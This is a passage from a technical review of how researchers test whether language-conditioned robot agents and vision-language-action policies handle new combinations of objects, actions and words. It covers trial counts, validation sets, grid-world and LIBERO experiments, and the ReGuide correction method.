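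A comparison needs more trials when the expected difference is smaller. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, estimates that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 unpaired trials per policy. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends 57 pairs of trials to detect a 20-point difference, assuming that the policies have different outcomes in 30% of the pairs. Detecting the same difference without pairing would take nearly 100 trials per policy. Neither paper's figure allows for variation between object combinations.

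For held-out combinations, the designer should also calculate the difference between the two agents' scores on each combination. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √K. If each agent's scores have a standard deviation of 30 points across combinations but the differences have one of only 15, 20 combinations give a standard error of 15/√20 = 3.4 points. The differences vary less because a combination that is hard for one agent is usually hard for the other.

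Other researchers can make such comparisons only if a paper publishes the outcome of each episode. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined claims of record scores on LIBERO, most of which came with only an average. They found that only 19.8% of the gains would be statistically significant whatever the individual outcomes had been. The other gains may be real, but the published averages are not enough to show it.

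### How selection raises a score

Training produces many versions of an agent, called checkpoints, and the designer has to choose one. Choosing the one with the best held-out score also selects for luck. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 60%, and the designer tests each in 100 separate episodes. The standard error is 4.9 points, and the best of ten such scores is on average 1.5 standard errors too high, so the designer would report about 67.5%. Choosing hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, by held-out score has the same effect. Jiang and colleagues disclose that they chose checkpoints for their own small test policy by its benchmark score.

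Reporting only the best runs also raises the average. If 16 runs differ only by luck, the best five will average about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean of all 16. With a standard deviation of 8 points, that adds nearly 9 points. Hermann and colleagues reported their best five of 16 runs, but the runs had different settings, which probably caused some of the differences between them.

When training stops can matter too. Lin and colleagues tested their agents on held-out instructions as soon as they succeeded in at least 80% of 1,000 training episodes. This makes agents with different training schedules easier to compare, because they have all learned the training tasks about equally well. An agent can cross such a threshold by luck, but the standard error is only 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 episodes, compared with 5.7 with 50. The more important limitation is that a single test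 cannot show whether the held-out score would have risen or fallen with further training.

The remedy is to withhold a second set of combinations, called a validation set. The designer uses it to choose the settings, the checkpoint and the stopping point, then evaluates the agent on the test combinations once. If the designer changes the agent after seeing its test score and tests it again, the test combinations have become part of the validation set.

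In a grid of 10 colours and 10 shapes, the designer can divide the colours and the shapes into five pairs each, then match each colour pair with one shape pair for the test and a different one for validation. Red and blue might go with ball and mug in the test, and with duck and pencil in validation. Each match produces four combinations, which gives 20 for the test and 20 for validation, and leaves 60 for training. Each colour still appears in training with six shapes, and each shape with six colours. The four test combinations from each match can also share a room, so that the agent can't identify the target by elimination or from one word of the instruction.

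### What to report

Technical settings can also change a score without any change to the agent. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) reports that π0 succeeded in 71.2% of LIBERO trials when it replanned every five steps, but in 65.9% when it carried out all 50 planned actions before replanning. In one task, a new simulator version changed the starting scene, and π0's successes rose from 11 to 37 out of 50.

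A report on a held-out combination test should therefore state:

- every withheld combination, with the number of episodes and successes for each
- what the control agent trained on, and its score on the same test
- the chance level, and people's scores under the same conditions
- the number of training runs and the score of each, including any left out of the average
- how the researchers chose the settings, checkpoint and stopping point, and which combinations they used to do so
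- whether each interval allows for variation between episodes, combinations and training runs
- whether the agents started from the same states
- the definition of success, the time limit, the simulator version and how often the agent plans again

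## What decides success in agents trained from scratch

An agent trained from scratch starts with random parameters, so it learns about ducks or the colour orange only from its training episodes. Researchers can therefore establish which combinations are new to it. They can also change one condition at a time, such as the number of objects or the position of the camera, and test whether the agent handles new combinations better. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2023 and used very small networks, although some groups have continued them since.

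### How the network joins words and images

Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues (2017) built test rooms in Doom, a first-person shooting game, for *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding*. The agent can turn left or right or move forward, and gets instructions such as "Go to the short green torch". Each room contains the target and four other objects, and the episode ends when the agent reaches any object or after 30 steps. The researchers trained the agent on 55 of the 70 instructions and kept the other 15, which contain new combinations of attributes and objects, for the test.

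Their main interest was in how the network should combine the instruction with the image. The vision part of the network produces 64 feature maps, each a grid of numbers that records where in the view some visual pattern occurs. The usual method, concatenation, simply adds the code for the instruction to the end of these numbers. With gated attention, the instruction instead sets a gate for each map:

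gated map i = aᵢ × feature map i

Each gate aᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the instruction. If one map responds to green things and another to torches, "green torch" can open both gates even if the two words never occurred together in training. Some gates came to match words, such as gate 36, which opened for pillars.

The table gives the success rates of agents trained by reinforcement learning. In easy rooms, the objects stand in a row in front of the agent. In medium rooms, they are at random places within view, and in hard rooms the agent may have to search for them.

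| Rooms | Gated attention, training instructions | Gated attention, held-out instructions | Concatenation, training instructions | Concatenation, held-out instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 81% | 100% | 80% |
| Medium | 89% | 75% | 80% | 54% |
| Hard | 83% | 73% | 24% | 12% |

The two agents differ most in the hard rooms, but this is weak evidence about combining objects because the concatenation agent had not learned the training instructions either. In the easy rooms, where both agents mastered the training instructions, the gates made no difference on the held-out ones. The best evidence for gated attention comes from the medium rooms, where scores dropped from training to held-out instructions by 14 points with gates and 26 without. Each score comes from only 100 episodes.

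Imitation worked less well. In hard rooms, agents with gated attention that learned from a program's perfect moves followed 29% or 30% of the held-out instructions, depending on the imitation method. Chaplot and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration. But the imitation agents also had no memory, which matters in a room where the target may be out of sight, so the missing memory may explain part of the gap.

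Logeswaran, Carvalho and Lee (2023), in *Learning Compositional Tasks from Language Instructions*, later used gated attention as a baseline in a harder test. Their agent works in a simulated kitchen and follows instructions that people wrote, such as "Move the knife near the table and slice the apple." Some held-out tasks pair two objects in a new way, such as putting a potato on a plate. Others pair an object with a new action. For instance, the agent has picked up lettuce and sliced other food, but has never sliced lettuce.

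The agent learns by Q-learning, in which a network estimates how much reward each available action will lead to and the agent picks the highest. The researchers compared a network that scores each pairing of action and object as a unit with one that adds two separate scores:

Q(slice, lettuce) = f(slice) + g(lettuce)

The score f depends on what the agent sees and the part of the instruction it is following, while g depends only on that part of the instruction. Suppose the agent has reached the words "slice the lettuce", f is 2 for slicing and 0 for picking up, and g is 3 for lettuce and 1 for bread. Slicing the lettuce then gets the highest total, 5, even though the agent has never done it.

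All the scores below are for wordings that the agent had not encountered in training.

| Agent | Training tasks | New pairs of objects | New pairs of action and object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction as a single code | 65% | 26% | 13% |
| Gated attention | 85% | 66% | 34% |
| Attention to parts of the instruction, one score per pairing | 85% | 44% | 34% |
| Attention to parts of the instruction, two scores added | 87% | 94% | 91% |

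The last two agents perform almost equally well on the training tasks, but their scores on new actions differ by 57 points. A designer who compared them only on training tasks would have had no reason to prefer either.

However, the sum works so well partly because it matches the simulator, where slicing is a single action whatever the object, so the action and the object can be scored separately. A simple sum could not represent cases where the right movement depends on the object, as with a real gripper. Logeswaran and colleagues also gave the agent the identity of every object in view, used only one kitchen, and rewarded each correct step. The 91% comes from only five tasks, all of which involve either putting a knife somewhere or slicing lettuce, so it covers a small sample of new pairings.

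More recent work also builds the parts of a task into the network. *Modeling Unseen Environments with Language-guided Composable Causal Components in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 18 simulated robot tasks to train a model of the environment with separate components for verbs and objects. The agent then practises each of nine test tasks, some of which include unknown words, for another 250,000 steps. Combinations the agent has practised are no longer held out, so this measures how quickly it adapts.

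### How many objects the agent practises with

Hill and colleagues used a plain network with concatenation, so their agent did not need a specialised architecture to lift withheld objects. It practised lifting 31 objects, mostly household items and toy blocks, and was then tested on 12 others. Eight of the 12 were vehicles, such as a bus, a rocket and the helicopter, and it had not lifted any vehicles in training. Its nearly perfect score is therefore more impressive than it would be if the test objects had been chosen at random.

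In the putting test, the agent practised placing 18 objects on a bed or a tray, then had to place ten others that it had only lifted during training. It succeeded in more than 90% of trials. When the researchers repeated the test to compare the 3D room with a grid world, the agent in the 3D room succeeded in only 63%.

The experiment used ten objects, reduced from 28 to suit the grid world. The agent practised putting three of them on the bed and was tested on the other seven. With only three objects, an agent can do perfectly in training by learning a separate routine for each, such as what to do when the instruction contains "put" and "mug", whereas a general routine for putting is more useful with 18. This probably explains most of the drop, but the total vocabulary was also smaller, and the agent practised putting a smaller share of the objects. The experiment does not separate these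 effects.

The same pattern appears in the negation test, where the researchers deliberately varied how many objects the agent practised with "not".

| Objects practised with "not" | Success in training | Success with other objects |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

Hill and colleagues suspect that an agent trained with few objects treats "not a box" as a name for everything else in the training set. Such an agent would have no general idea of "not" to apply to a new object such as a racket. With more training objects, the agent gets slightly worse at the training instructions but much better at new ones. However, the kind of object changed along with the number, because the set of 100 included many pieces of furniture, for example, and was not just the earlier 40 plus 60 more. The test set had only eight objects.

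#### Stopping before the agent overfits

An agent may need far fewer than 100 objects. *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (León, Shanahan and Belardinelli, 2020) tested the same kind of negation in two grid worlds. Each test room had one object that earned a reward and one that brought a penalty. Some instructions directed the agent to the rewarding object, and others, called deceptive, directed it to the penalised one. An agent that follows instructions should score well on the first kind and badly on the second, while an agent that has only learned to move around efficiently should score about the same on both.

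With 20 training objects and the type of vision network that Hill and colleagues had used, the fully trained agent scored 1.18 on reliable negated instructions and 1.61 on deceptive ones, where 1 is the score of an agent that moves at random. It tended to do the opposite of what it was told. The researchers then used separate validation objects to choose an earlier version of the agent, which scored 3.09 on the reliable instructions and 1.26 on the deceptive ones. Its scores on instructions without "not" were almost the same as the fully trained agent's. So the agent had learned a usable form of negation and then lost it with further training.

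León and colleagues got negation to work even with six training objects, by matching the filters of the vision network to the size of the grid's tiles. One such agent scored 2.01 on reliable instructions and 0.41 on deceptive ones. A camera image of a 3D room has no tiles to match, so this solution doesn't transfer directly. But the weak results with 6 and 40 objects in the 3D room may be partly due to training for too long or to an unsuitable vision network, not only to vocabulary size.

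#### A larger vocabulary in 2025

Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, varied the vocabulary on a larger scale. A simulated robot with two wheels and an arm learned commands such as "push left red pillar". With six verbs, six colours and five shapes (180 commands), the robot trained on 60 commands and succeeded on 85.1% of trials with the other 120. With four verbs, four colours and three shapes (48 commands), it also trained on a third of the commands, but succeeded on only 29% of trials with the rest. It did well on the training commands in both cases.

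The smaller vocabulary also meant that the robot saw each word in fewer training commands. A verb appeared in ten on average with the large vocabulary and in four with the small one. The result therefore supports the idea that an agent needs to see each word combined with enough different words, as the putting and negation tests also suggest. It does not show that a larger vocabulary would help if each word were still combined with the same number of other words.

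The design may also have let the robot hear the names of untrained combinations during training. Whenever the robot completes any task, even by accident, a "tutor" names what it has just done. Rooms contain randomly chosen distractors, so the robot could push an untrained combination and hear its name. Tinker and colleagues do not say whether they excluded the untrained commands from this feedback. If they did not, the robot may have learned what these commands meant without ever having to obey them in training.

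The timing of the test made a large difference here too. The robots that reached 85.1% got an extra reward for actions with surprising results. Without this curiosity reward, robots reached only 41% after the same amount of training but 80.8% after twice as much. All the robots learned the training commands first and the untrained ones later, so an early test would have made it look as if they had only memorized the training commands.

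A larger vocabulary helped less in *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action*, an earlier paper from the same laboratory. Its robot-arm model learned from recorded movements and was scored on the movements it planned rather than on moving the arm. When the model trained on about 80% of the combinations, its success rate on the rest was 57% with nine combinations in total and 71% with 40. When it trained on about 40% or less, it did poorly at every vocabulary size. In most failures, it planned a competent movement for the wrong colour or action, so it had trouble with the combination rather than the movement.

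### Where the camera is

Hill and colleagues also asked whether the environment itself affects how well an agent combines what it knows. They gave the putting task with ten objects to agents in three environments, with five training runs in each:

| Environment | Success with withheld objects | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world, whole room seen from above | 40% | 14 points |
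| Grid world, view centred on the agent | 60% | 14 points |
| 3D room, first-person view | 63% | 6 points |

In the first grid world, the agent sees all 9 × 9 squares, and its position in the image changes as it moves. In the centred version, it sees the 5 × 5 squares around it and is always in the middle of the image. A bed two squares to the left then looks the same wherever the agent is standing, so what it learns in one corner of the room also applies in the others.

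The centred view differs from the view from above in two other ways, and the researchers tested both. It hides part of the room, which might force the agent to develop a better memory. When they tried a centred view large enough to always show the whole room, the agent still scored 64%. In the view from above, an object that the agent carries also covers the agent, so it may lose track of where it is. Making the agent visible behind the object did not help, and it scored 38%.

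These controls give good reason to think that the centred view itself helped, although the 20-point gain is only just significant at the 5% level. The 3D room's advantage over the view from above is statistically clearer, but its three-point lead over the centred grid world could easily be chance. For putting, there is no sign that a third dimension helps once the agent has a centred view.

The colour and shape task provides even less support for 3D, because the 3D room's lead (97% against 91%) was not significant with only five runs in each environment. The test was also easy and narrow. It withheld only four pairs, red or green with a hat or an ice lolly, and each of these colours had appeared with eight other shapes in training. Both scores were close to 100%, which left little room for a difference to show.

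#### A moving camera and a still image

The largest effect came from letting the agent move. Hill and colleagues trained a classifier, with nearly the same network as the agent, on single images, each the first frame of an episode. Given an instruction such as "find a red ball", the classifier predicted whether the target was on the left or right of the image. On withheld colour-shape pairs, it scored 80%, while an agent that could walk up to the objects scored 100%. In training, the classifier had scored 95% and the agent 100%.

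The classifier's 80% score on still images is little evidence that it combined colour and shape, because the distractor always shared one of the two with the target. If both kinds of distractor were equally common, a classifier that understood only the colour word or only the shape word would score 75%.

The researchers suggest that the agent generalises better because it sees each object from many angles during training. That is plausible, but the agent also gets varied views during the test, because it can move closer before it chooses. The agent also learned from rewards, whereas the classifier learned from correct answers. Training a classifier on frames from whole episodes and testing it on single images would show how much of the 20-point difference comes from variety in training.

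### Do rich environments produce better generalisation?

Hill and colleagues conclude from these results that systematic behaviour may emerge when an agent learns in a rich environment, and that simplified tests can hide it. Their experiments support the more specific claims that a view centred on the agent helps with putting tasks and that moving around a room gives better results than looking at one picture of it. The experiments don't show that realism itself helps.

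The 2D and 3D worlds differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of richness. The agent has four actions in the grid and 26 in the 3D room. The grid's objects are simple symbols, such as triangles and plus signs, while the room contains models of everyday things. In the grid, the agent "lifts" an object just by walking onto its square. A direct test of richness would keep the same 3D room and tasks, and vary only the textures, the lighting or the number of viewpoints. The orange duck experiment used a much richer room, but had no plainer room for comparison.

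Agents trained in a 2D world can also generalise well. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2018), in *Interactive Grounded Language Acquisition and Generalization in a 2D World*, trained an agent in a small maze with 119 kinds of object, eight colours and nine spatial relations. Its view was centred on itself, and its network matched each word to places in the image before selecting a move. When half of all word pairs were withheld from training, the agent followed 84.3% of navigation commands that contained a withheld pair, compared with 90.5% when no pairs were withheld. The agent had the centred view and large vocabulary that helped in the other studies, although its maze did not resemble a realistic room.

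The same study shows how a network can succeed without combining words. One comparison model did surprisingly well on commands to go between two objects, even when their names were new to it. Yu and colleagues found that it detected any two objects with a gap between them, without recognising either.

Language might also have helped Hill and colleagues' agents, because instructions such as "find a red ball" already separate colour from shape. To check this, the researchers filled a grid with four copies of one object and four of another. An agent earned a reward for each object of the correct type, and the episode ended if it picked up the wrong type. One agent was told which type was correct, while the other had to guess and then continue with the type that earned a reward. When episodes with a wrong first guess were excluded, both agents' performance fell by about the same amount on colour-shape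 pairs that were new to them. Language therefore cannot be the only source of the generalisation, at least on this simple task.

#### The objection that it is only interpolation

Hill and colleagues accept that one can always describe their results as interpolation, with the agents only filling small gaps between things they have already practised. On this view, an agent that has found helicopters and lifted 31 other objects needs to learn little more to lift a helicopter. Hill and colleagues decline to argue the philosophical point, but reply that the test instructions differ in kind from the training data.

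This shows that the test was fair, but it does not answer the sceptic's objection. The instruction "Find something that is not a racket" was just as new to the agent that had practised negation with six objects, and that agent did worse than chance. So we cannot infer how an agent arrives at the right answer from the newness of the instruction alone.

An experiment on exceptions gives better evidence about whether robots store each command separately. Tinker and colleagues swapped the meanings of two commands, so that "watch magenta pillar" earned a reward only if the robot went near the green pole, and "be near green pole" only if it watched the magenta pillar. Nine of ten robots began to learn these exceptions, then got worse at them, and later recovered. Halfway through training, the network represented "watch magenta pillar" much like the other "watch" commands. The robots had apparently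 started to apply the usual meaning of "watch" even where training rewarded something else, much as children who have said "went" begin to say "goed". Storing each command separately would not explain this mistake.

### Teaching the elements first

Children usually learn single words before they combine them, and several groups have tried the same order with agents. In *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement*, Lin, Azaman and colleagues (2023) placed agents in a 3D room with four objects, drawn from five colours and five shapes. The agents trained on 20 colour-shape pairs and were tested on the other five. Agents that trained on pairs from the start needed about 95,000 episodes to reach the target score on the withheld pairs. Agents that first learned from one-word instructions, such as "blue" or "cube", then needed only 5,500 episodes with pairs.

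The reported twentyfold speed-up does not count the 168,000 episodes of one-word training. With those episodes included, the agents that learned single words first took almost twice as long as those that did not. One-word training is worthwhile only if the agent can use what it learned for more than one later task.

The case for starting with single words is stronger in a harder test, where agents got instructions with a colour and two shapes, such as "red sphere cylinder". They had not trained on instructions of this kind. A perfect episode earns 10 points, and collisions reduce the score. On new combinations, agents that had learned single words first averaged 5.6 points, while agents that had trained only on pairs for the same total number of episodes averaged −23.2. Agents with less than half as much training on pairs averaged −5.1, so extra practice on pairs made the agents worse at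 longer instructions. This resembles the overfitting that León and colleagues found with negation. However, only three agents trained under each condition.

In the kitchen study, Logeswaran and colleagues found that an agent first trained to pick things up learned the longer tasks about twice as fast as one without that training. They did not compare how well the two agents handled held-out tasks, so the result is evidence about learning speed and not about handling new combinations.

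#### Determiners and prepositions

In their 2025 study, Lin and colleagues moved on to words for quantities and relations. One set of rooms used eight determiners, such as "few" for two or three objects and "many" for seven to nine. Another used eight prepositions, as in "green capsule on red cube". They trained some agents on all eight words from the start and others on two or four words before adding the rest.

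| Words learned, in order | Episodes to reach 80% in training | Success on held-out instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 determiners | 0.87 million | 77.5% |
| 4, then 8 determiners | 0.77 million | 79.0% |
| 2, then 4, then 8 determiners | 0.82 million | 76.0% |
| 8 prepositions | not reached after 3.5 million | 24.8% |
| 4, then 8 prepositions | 2.87 million | 76.1% |
| 2, then 4, then 8 prepositions | 2.18 million | 76.4% |

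Agents learned the preposition task only with a gradual start, and otherwise guessed among four targets. For determiners, a gradual start reduced the number of episodes needed by about a tenth at most. Every agent that reached 80% in training scored between 76% and 79% on held-out instructions, with or without a gradual start, so the order of teaching had no visible effect on how well the agents combined what they had learned.

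Lin and colleagues conclude that prepositions are harder than determiners. The preposition rooms were harder, but they also had 6,000 instructions instead of 200, and each instruction described two sets of objects instead of one. To test whether the words themselves are harder, the researchers would have to compare equal numbers of instructions of similar length.

The held-out scores are also less convincing than they appear. The withheld pairs combined a determiner with a shape, such as "few" with "cube", but the instructions also named a colour. If the instruction is "few black cubes", one distractor is a few objects of a random colour and shape, another is a different number of black cubes, and the third is random. If the program draws colours and shapes evenly, an agent that used only "few" and "black" would find the target in about 90% of rooms, more than any of these agents achieved.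 The agents could therefore have reached their scores without combining "few" with "cube", or even without learning the shapes. The preposition rooms have the same weakness. Adding a distractor such as "few black spheres" would fix it.

In most of their 2023 experiments, Lin and colleagues gave the agent separate codes for colour and shape, so it did not have to learn which words belonged together. In one version, they replaced these codes with the text part of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The agent then reached the target score on withheld pairs after about 73,000 episodes instead of 95,000. It also averaged 6.9 points out of 10 with five colours that had never appeared in its training rooms, such as cyan and purple. But CLIP had already learned how the words for these colours relate to those for the training colours, so this agent did not start from scratch.

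## How pretrained robot policies handle recombined tasks

VLAs have an advantage over agents trained from scratch because their image-and-text models already link many words to what the camera shows. In principle, they then need robot demonstrations only to learn how to move the arm. Most tests of whether this helps with new combinations use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves bowls, groceries and other household objects.

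LIBERO's standard version has 40 tasks in four suites of ten. In the Spatial suite, the arm picks up a bowl from various places, and in the Object suite it puts various groceries in a basket. The Goal suite's tasks all start from the same scene. The Long suite has longer tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove. Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations. Researchers usually fine-tune a pretrained policy on these demonstrations, then test it on the same 40 tasks. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven VLAs on the standard tasks, and six scored between 92.5% and 97.0%.

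### A test that nearly repeats training

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that each test task has the same instruction, objects, scene and goal as a training task. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and by so little that a person would hardly notice. A policy could therefore score well by storing 40 routines and adjusting them slightly.

The extended benchmark changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the background or the task itself. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 all score above 90% on the standard test, but their success rates fell to zero or near zero under many of the position and task changes. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded in 38% of trials in the Goal suite when object positions changed, while the other two policies scored zero.

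Zhou and colleagues conclude that the high standard scores mostly reflect memorisation. They altered the task "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" in three ways. When they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the salad dressing, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they changed the instruction to "fdsgfdsgsd", it reached for the salad dressing as usual.

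These examples are qualitative, and a nonsense instruction has no right answer, so doing the usual task isn't clearly a mistake. The policies also can't be ignoring language altogether. All ten tasks in the Goal suite share a scene, so a policy that ignored the instruction would succeed about 10% of the time. π0.5 succeeded about 97% of the time when Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) tested it for *Same Scene, Different Task*. It must use the words at least to distinguish ten familiar instructions, but that is much easier than following an instruction that combines them in a new way.

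### Five new pairs in a familiar scene

Yang and colleagues tested new combinations directly. Six of the Goal suite's tasks involve putting a wine bottle, a bowl or some cream cheese in one of five places. That leaves nine untrained pairs of object and place, and they chose five of these before testing any policy. They left out pairs that might be physically difficult and built the new instructions from phrases in the old ones. Some of the pairs may still have appeared in the policies' pretraining data, which is also a problem for newer policies such as π0.7.

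The table shows how four publicly released policies performed. π0-FAST is a variant of π0, and GR00T N1.7 is a VLA from Nvidia. The last three columns show what the policies did instead when they failed to do the instructed task on the new pairs.

| Policy | Success, trained pairs | Success, new pairs | Did a trained task with the same object | Did a trained task with the same destination | Did none of the tasks |
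|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.6% | 2.9% | 9.6% | 48.8% | 38.1% |
| π0.5 | 97.4% | 50.9% | 38.4% | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| π0-FAST | 88.8% | 19.5% | 41.9% | 4.1% | 33.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.1% | 2.0% | 39.3% | 25.5% | 31.3% |

When π0.5 failed, it usually moved the right object to the wrong place. For example, when told to put the wine bottle on the stove, it put the bottle on the rack, as it had in training. π0 more often moved the wrong object to the right place. In both cases, the arm completed a whole task from training that matched part of the instruction.

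The averages come from only five pairs, and results varied widely between pairs. π0-FAST put the cream cheese on the plate in 88% of trials but scored no more than 7.3% on any other new pair.

### Changing one thing at a time

The benchmark from Zhang and colleagues covers more kinds of novelty. It has 16 test tasks, each of which changes one thing about a LIBERO training task:

- the destination, such as putting cream cheese in a drawer instead of a bowl
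- the target object, such as putting chocolate pudding on a plate instead of a mug
- the object, replaced by one that the arm never handled in the training suites, such as a yellow book
- the scene, such as putting alphabet soup in a basket on a different table.

The researchers placed objects and destinations only at positions the arm had already worked with in that scene, so failures are less likely to come from unfamiliar positions than in LIBERO-PRO. They gave every policy 50 trials per task from the same starting states, plus 500 trials on ten unmodified tasks.

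| Policy | Unmodified tasks | New destination | New target | Never-handled object | New scene | All 16 changed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6% | 13.5% | 1.5% | 34.5% | 6.5% | 14.0% |
| π0 | 86.0% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 27.0% | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| π0.5 | 94.0% | 40.5% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 41.0% | 39.0% |
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 39.0% | 9.5% | 34.0% | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.6% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 13.0% |

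Some tasks involve objects that are never handled in the robot demonstrations, so they are not strictly held-out combinations. Excluding these tasks lowers the average to 35.5% for π0.5, 8.0% for GR00T N1.7 and 7.2% for OpenVLA-OFT.

The instructions in the new scenes were exactly the same as in training, but four of the five policies still almost always failed. π0.5 put the alphabet soup in the basket in 37 of 50 trials on one kitchen counter and in none on another table.

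The paper reports a margin of ±3.4 points on π0.5's average of 39.0%, but the margin is about ±18 points when the variation between the 16 tasks is included. The drop from 94% is still clear.

GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 92 of 350 trials in the Goal suite's scene, where it had learned ten different tasks, and in 12 of 450 trials elsewhere. This fits the findings of Xing and colleagues on shortcuts in scenes with few tasks. However, half of the 92 successes came from a single task in which the trained movement was already correct.

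Three of the tasks with the wine bottle and the cream cheese also appear in the study by Yang and colleagues, so the results can be compared. π0.5 scored 66%, 48% and 18% in one study and 77%, 52% and 25% in the other. GR00T N1.7 scored 42%, 12% and 20% for Zhang and colleagues, who fine-tuned it themselves, but at most 1% for Yang and colleagues, who used a released version. GR00T N1.7's ability to recombine tasks may therefore depend a lot on how a team fine-tunes it.

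### Why a never-handled object looked easier

Surprisingly, π0.5 did better with objects it had never handled (49.5%) than with familiar objects in a new role (25.0%). The results for the individual tasks explain most of this difference.

| New target | π0.5 | Never-handled object | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moka pot on the plate | 4/50 | Macaroni box in the basket | 3/50 |
| Chocolate pudding on the plate | 13/50 | Yellow book on the plate | 19/50 |
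| Cream cheese on the plate | 9/50 | Yellow book in the basket | 27/50 |
| Wine bottle on the plate | 24/50 | White bowl on the plate | 50/50 |

In training, the arm had put a black bowl on the same plate. The researchers included the white bowl as a reference task, which the arm could solve by ignoring the instruction and repeating its trained movement. Without this task, π0.5's score with never-handled objects drops to 49 out of 150, or 33%. The remaining lead of about eight points could easily be due to chance in the choice of tasks.

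If some of the difference is real, the training demonstrations may explain it. In them, the arm always carried the cream cheese from that scene to the bowl, so seeing or holding it may trigger that movement. No yellow book appeared in the demonstrations, so the arm had not learned to take it anywhere else. The failures that Yang and colleagues recorded for π0.5 are consistent with this, since it most often took the named object to one of its trained destinations. To test this properly, a designer could put a familiar object and a similarly shaped one the arm had never handled in the same spot, with the same destination.

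### How ReGuide works

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the policies still knew how to grasp and place objects but were going to the wrong ones. They wrote a program, ReGuide, that corrects where the arm goes without changing the policy's parameters. It works as follows:

1. A separate module identifies the object and destination in the instruction and gives their positions.
2. ReGuide finds the training scene that looks most like the current one and lists the objects and destinations from its tasks. These are the places where habit might take the arm.
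3. The policy plans several movements at a time. ReGuide adds them to the gripper's current position to predict where it will end up. If that point is in the approach zone of a wrong object, ReGuide takes control. It also does so if the gripper is at the wrong angle or has made no progress for 40 steps.
4. ReGuide moves the gripper to a position near the right object from which grasps of that kind of object typically began in the demonstrations. For a never-handled object, it uses the demonstrations for the object with the most similar shape.
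5. It discards the policy's old plan and hands back control. The policy makes a new plan from the current camera images and grasps the object.
6. While the arm carries the object, ReGuide checks the destination in a similar way and can take control again.

After returning control, ReGuide also limits the arm to movements similar to those in the demonstrations. If the arm stalls above the right destination, ReGuide itself can lower and release the object.

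With ReGuide, success on the 16 changed tasks rose from 14.0% to 70.8% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 39.0% to 94.5% for π0.5 and from 13.0% to 69.1% for GR00T N1.7. Success on the unmodified tasks changed by less than one percentage point.

### What the gain shows about the cause of failure

Taking the gripper to the right place would have helped little if the policies had lost the ability to grasp objects in new combinations. A simpler experiment gives more direct evidence that they kept it. The researchers moved π0.5's gripper to the right object once, at the start of each trial, and then left the policy alone. On eight tasks with new targets or scenes, it grasped the object in 95.8% of trials, up from 64.5%, and completed the task in 66.5%, up from 34.0%. Many failures therefore came after the grasp. In one of the new scenes, π0.5 went from never grasping the soup to always grasping it, but never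 got it into the basket.

Another experiment tested whether π0.5 contributed anything after the handover by replacing its movements with a fixed routine that lowered and closed the gripper. In trials where ReGuide first handed back control before the grasp, the policy completed 510 of 531 and the fixed routine 52 of 513. The policy's own grasping skill was therefore needed in most of these trials.

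The evidence about placing is weaker. When the first handover came after the grasp, π0.5 completed 126 of 130 trials. But 103 of 130 trials succeeded even when the researchers replaced its movements with no movement, because ReGuide could take over again and finish the task. The 126 successes are therefore little evidence that the policy can place a familiar object somewhere new.

Wrong choices also don't explain every failure. With ReGuide, π0.5 put the moka pot on the plate in 49 of 50 trials, while OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7 each did so in only two. Those two policies usually reached the pot but couldn't grasp it.

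#### Exact positions from the simulator

In the main experiment, ReGuide read the correct object and destination from the task's specification, and their exact positions from the simulator. It therefore didn't have to work out which object the instruction meant, which is the choice π0.5 had been getting wrong. The 94.5% measures how well the policy can act once something else has made that choice, not compositional generalisation.

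The researchers also ran a version that located the objects with a camera, a depth sensor and an object detector, and it succeeded in 87.5% of trials, so the method keeps most of its gain without exact positions. The detector still had a list of the kinds of object in the scene and their dimensions. The instructions were simple, so the experiments don't show whether the method would work with ambiguous instructions or ones that require the arm to compare several objects.

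#### A check on a real arm

The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on a real robot arm with 250 demonstrations of five tasks. In three of them, the arm put a tennis ball in a basket, a medicine bottle on a cake stand and a biscuit box on a plate. In the other two, it pushed the ball or the bottle a short way towards a destination. The test recombined these objects and destinations and added two objects that were not in the demonstrations. ReGuide located everything with cameras and measured dimensions.

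| Tasks | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with ReGuide |
|---|---|---|
| Trained tasks | 43/50 | 46/50 |
| Recombined pick-and-place tasks | 7/60 | 53/60 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 8/20 | 17/20 |
| Recombined pushes | 0/20 | 20/20 |

Adding ReGuide to π0.5 raised success across all the new tasks from 15% to 90%. Both versions started from the same layouts, and π0.5 without ReGuide never succeeded on a new task where the version with ReGuide failed. Its seven successes on recombined pick-and-place tasks all came from one pairing, the medicine bottle and the plate.

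The pushes are weaker evidence that π0.5 had kept its skills, because ReGuide controlled much of each push. Without the pushes, successes still rose from 15 to 70 out of 80. The test used only one arm and one policy, and the person operating the robot judged whether each trial succeeded.

### Other remedies and their splits

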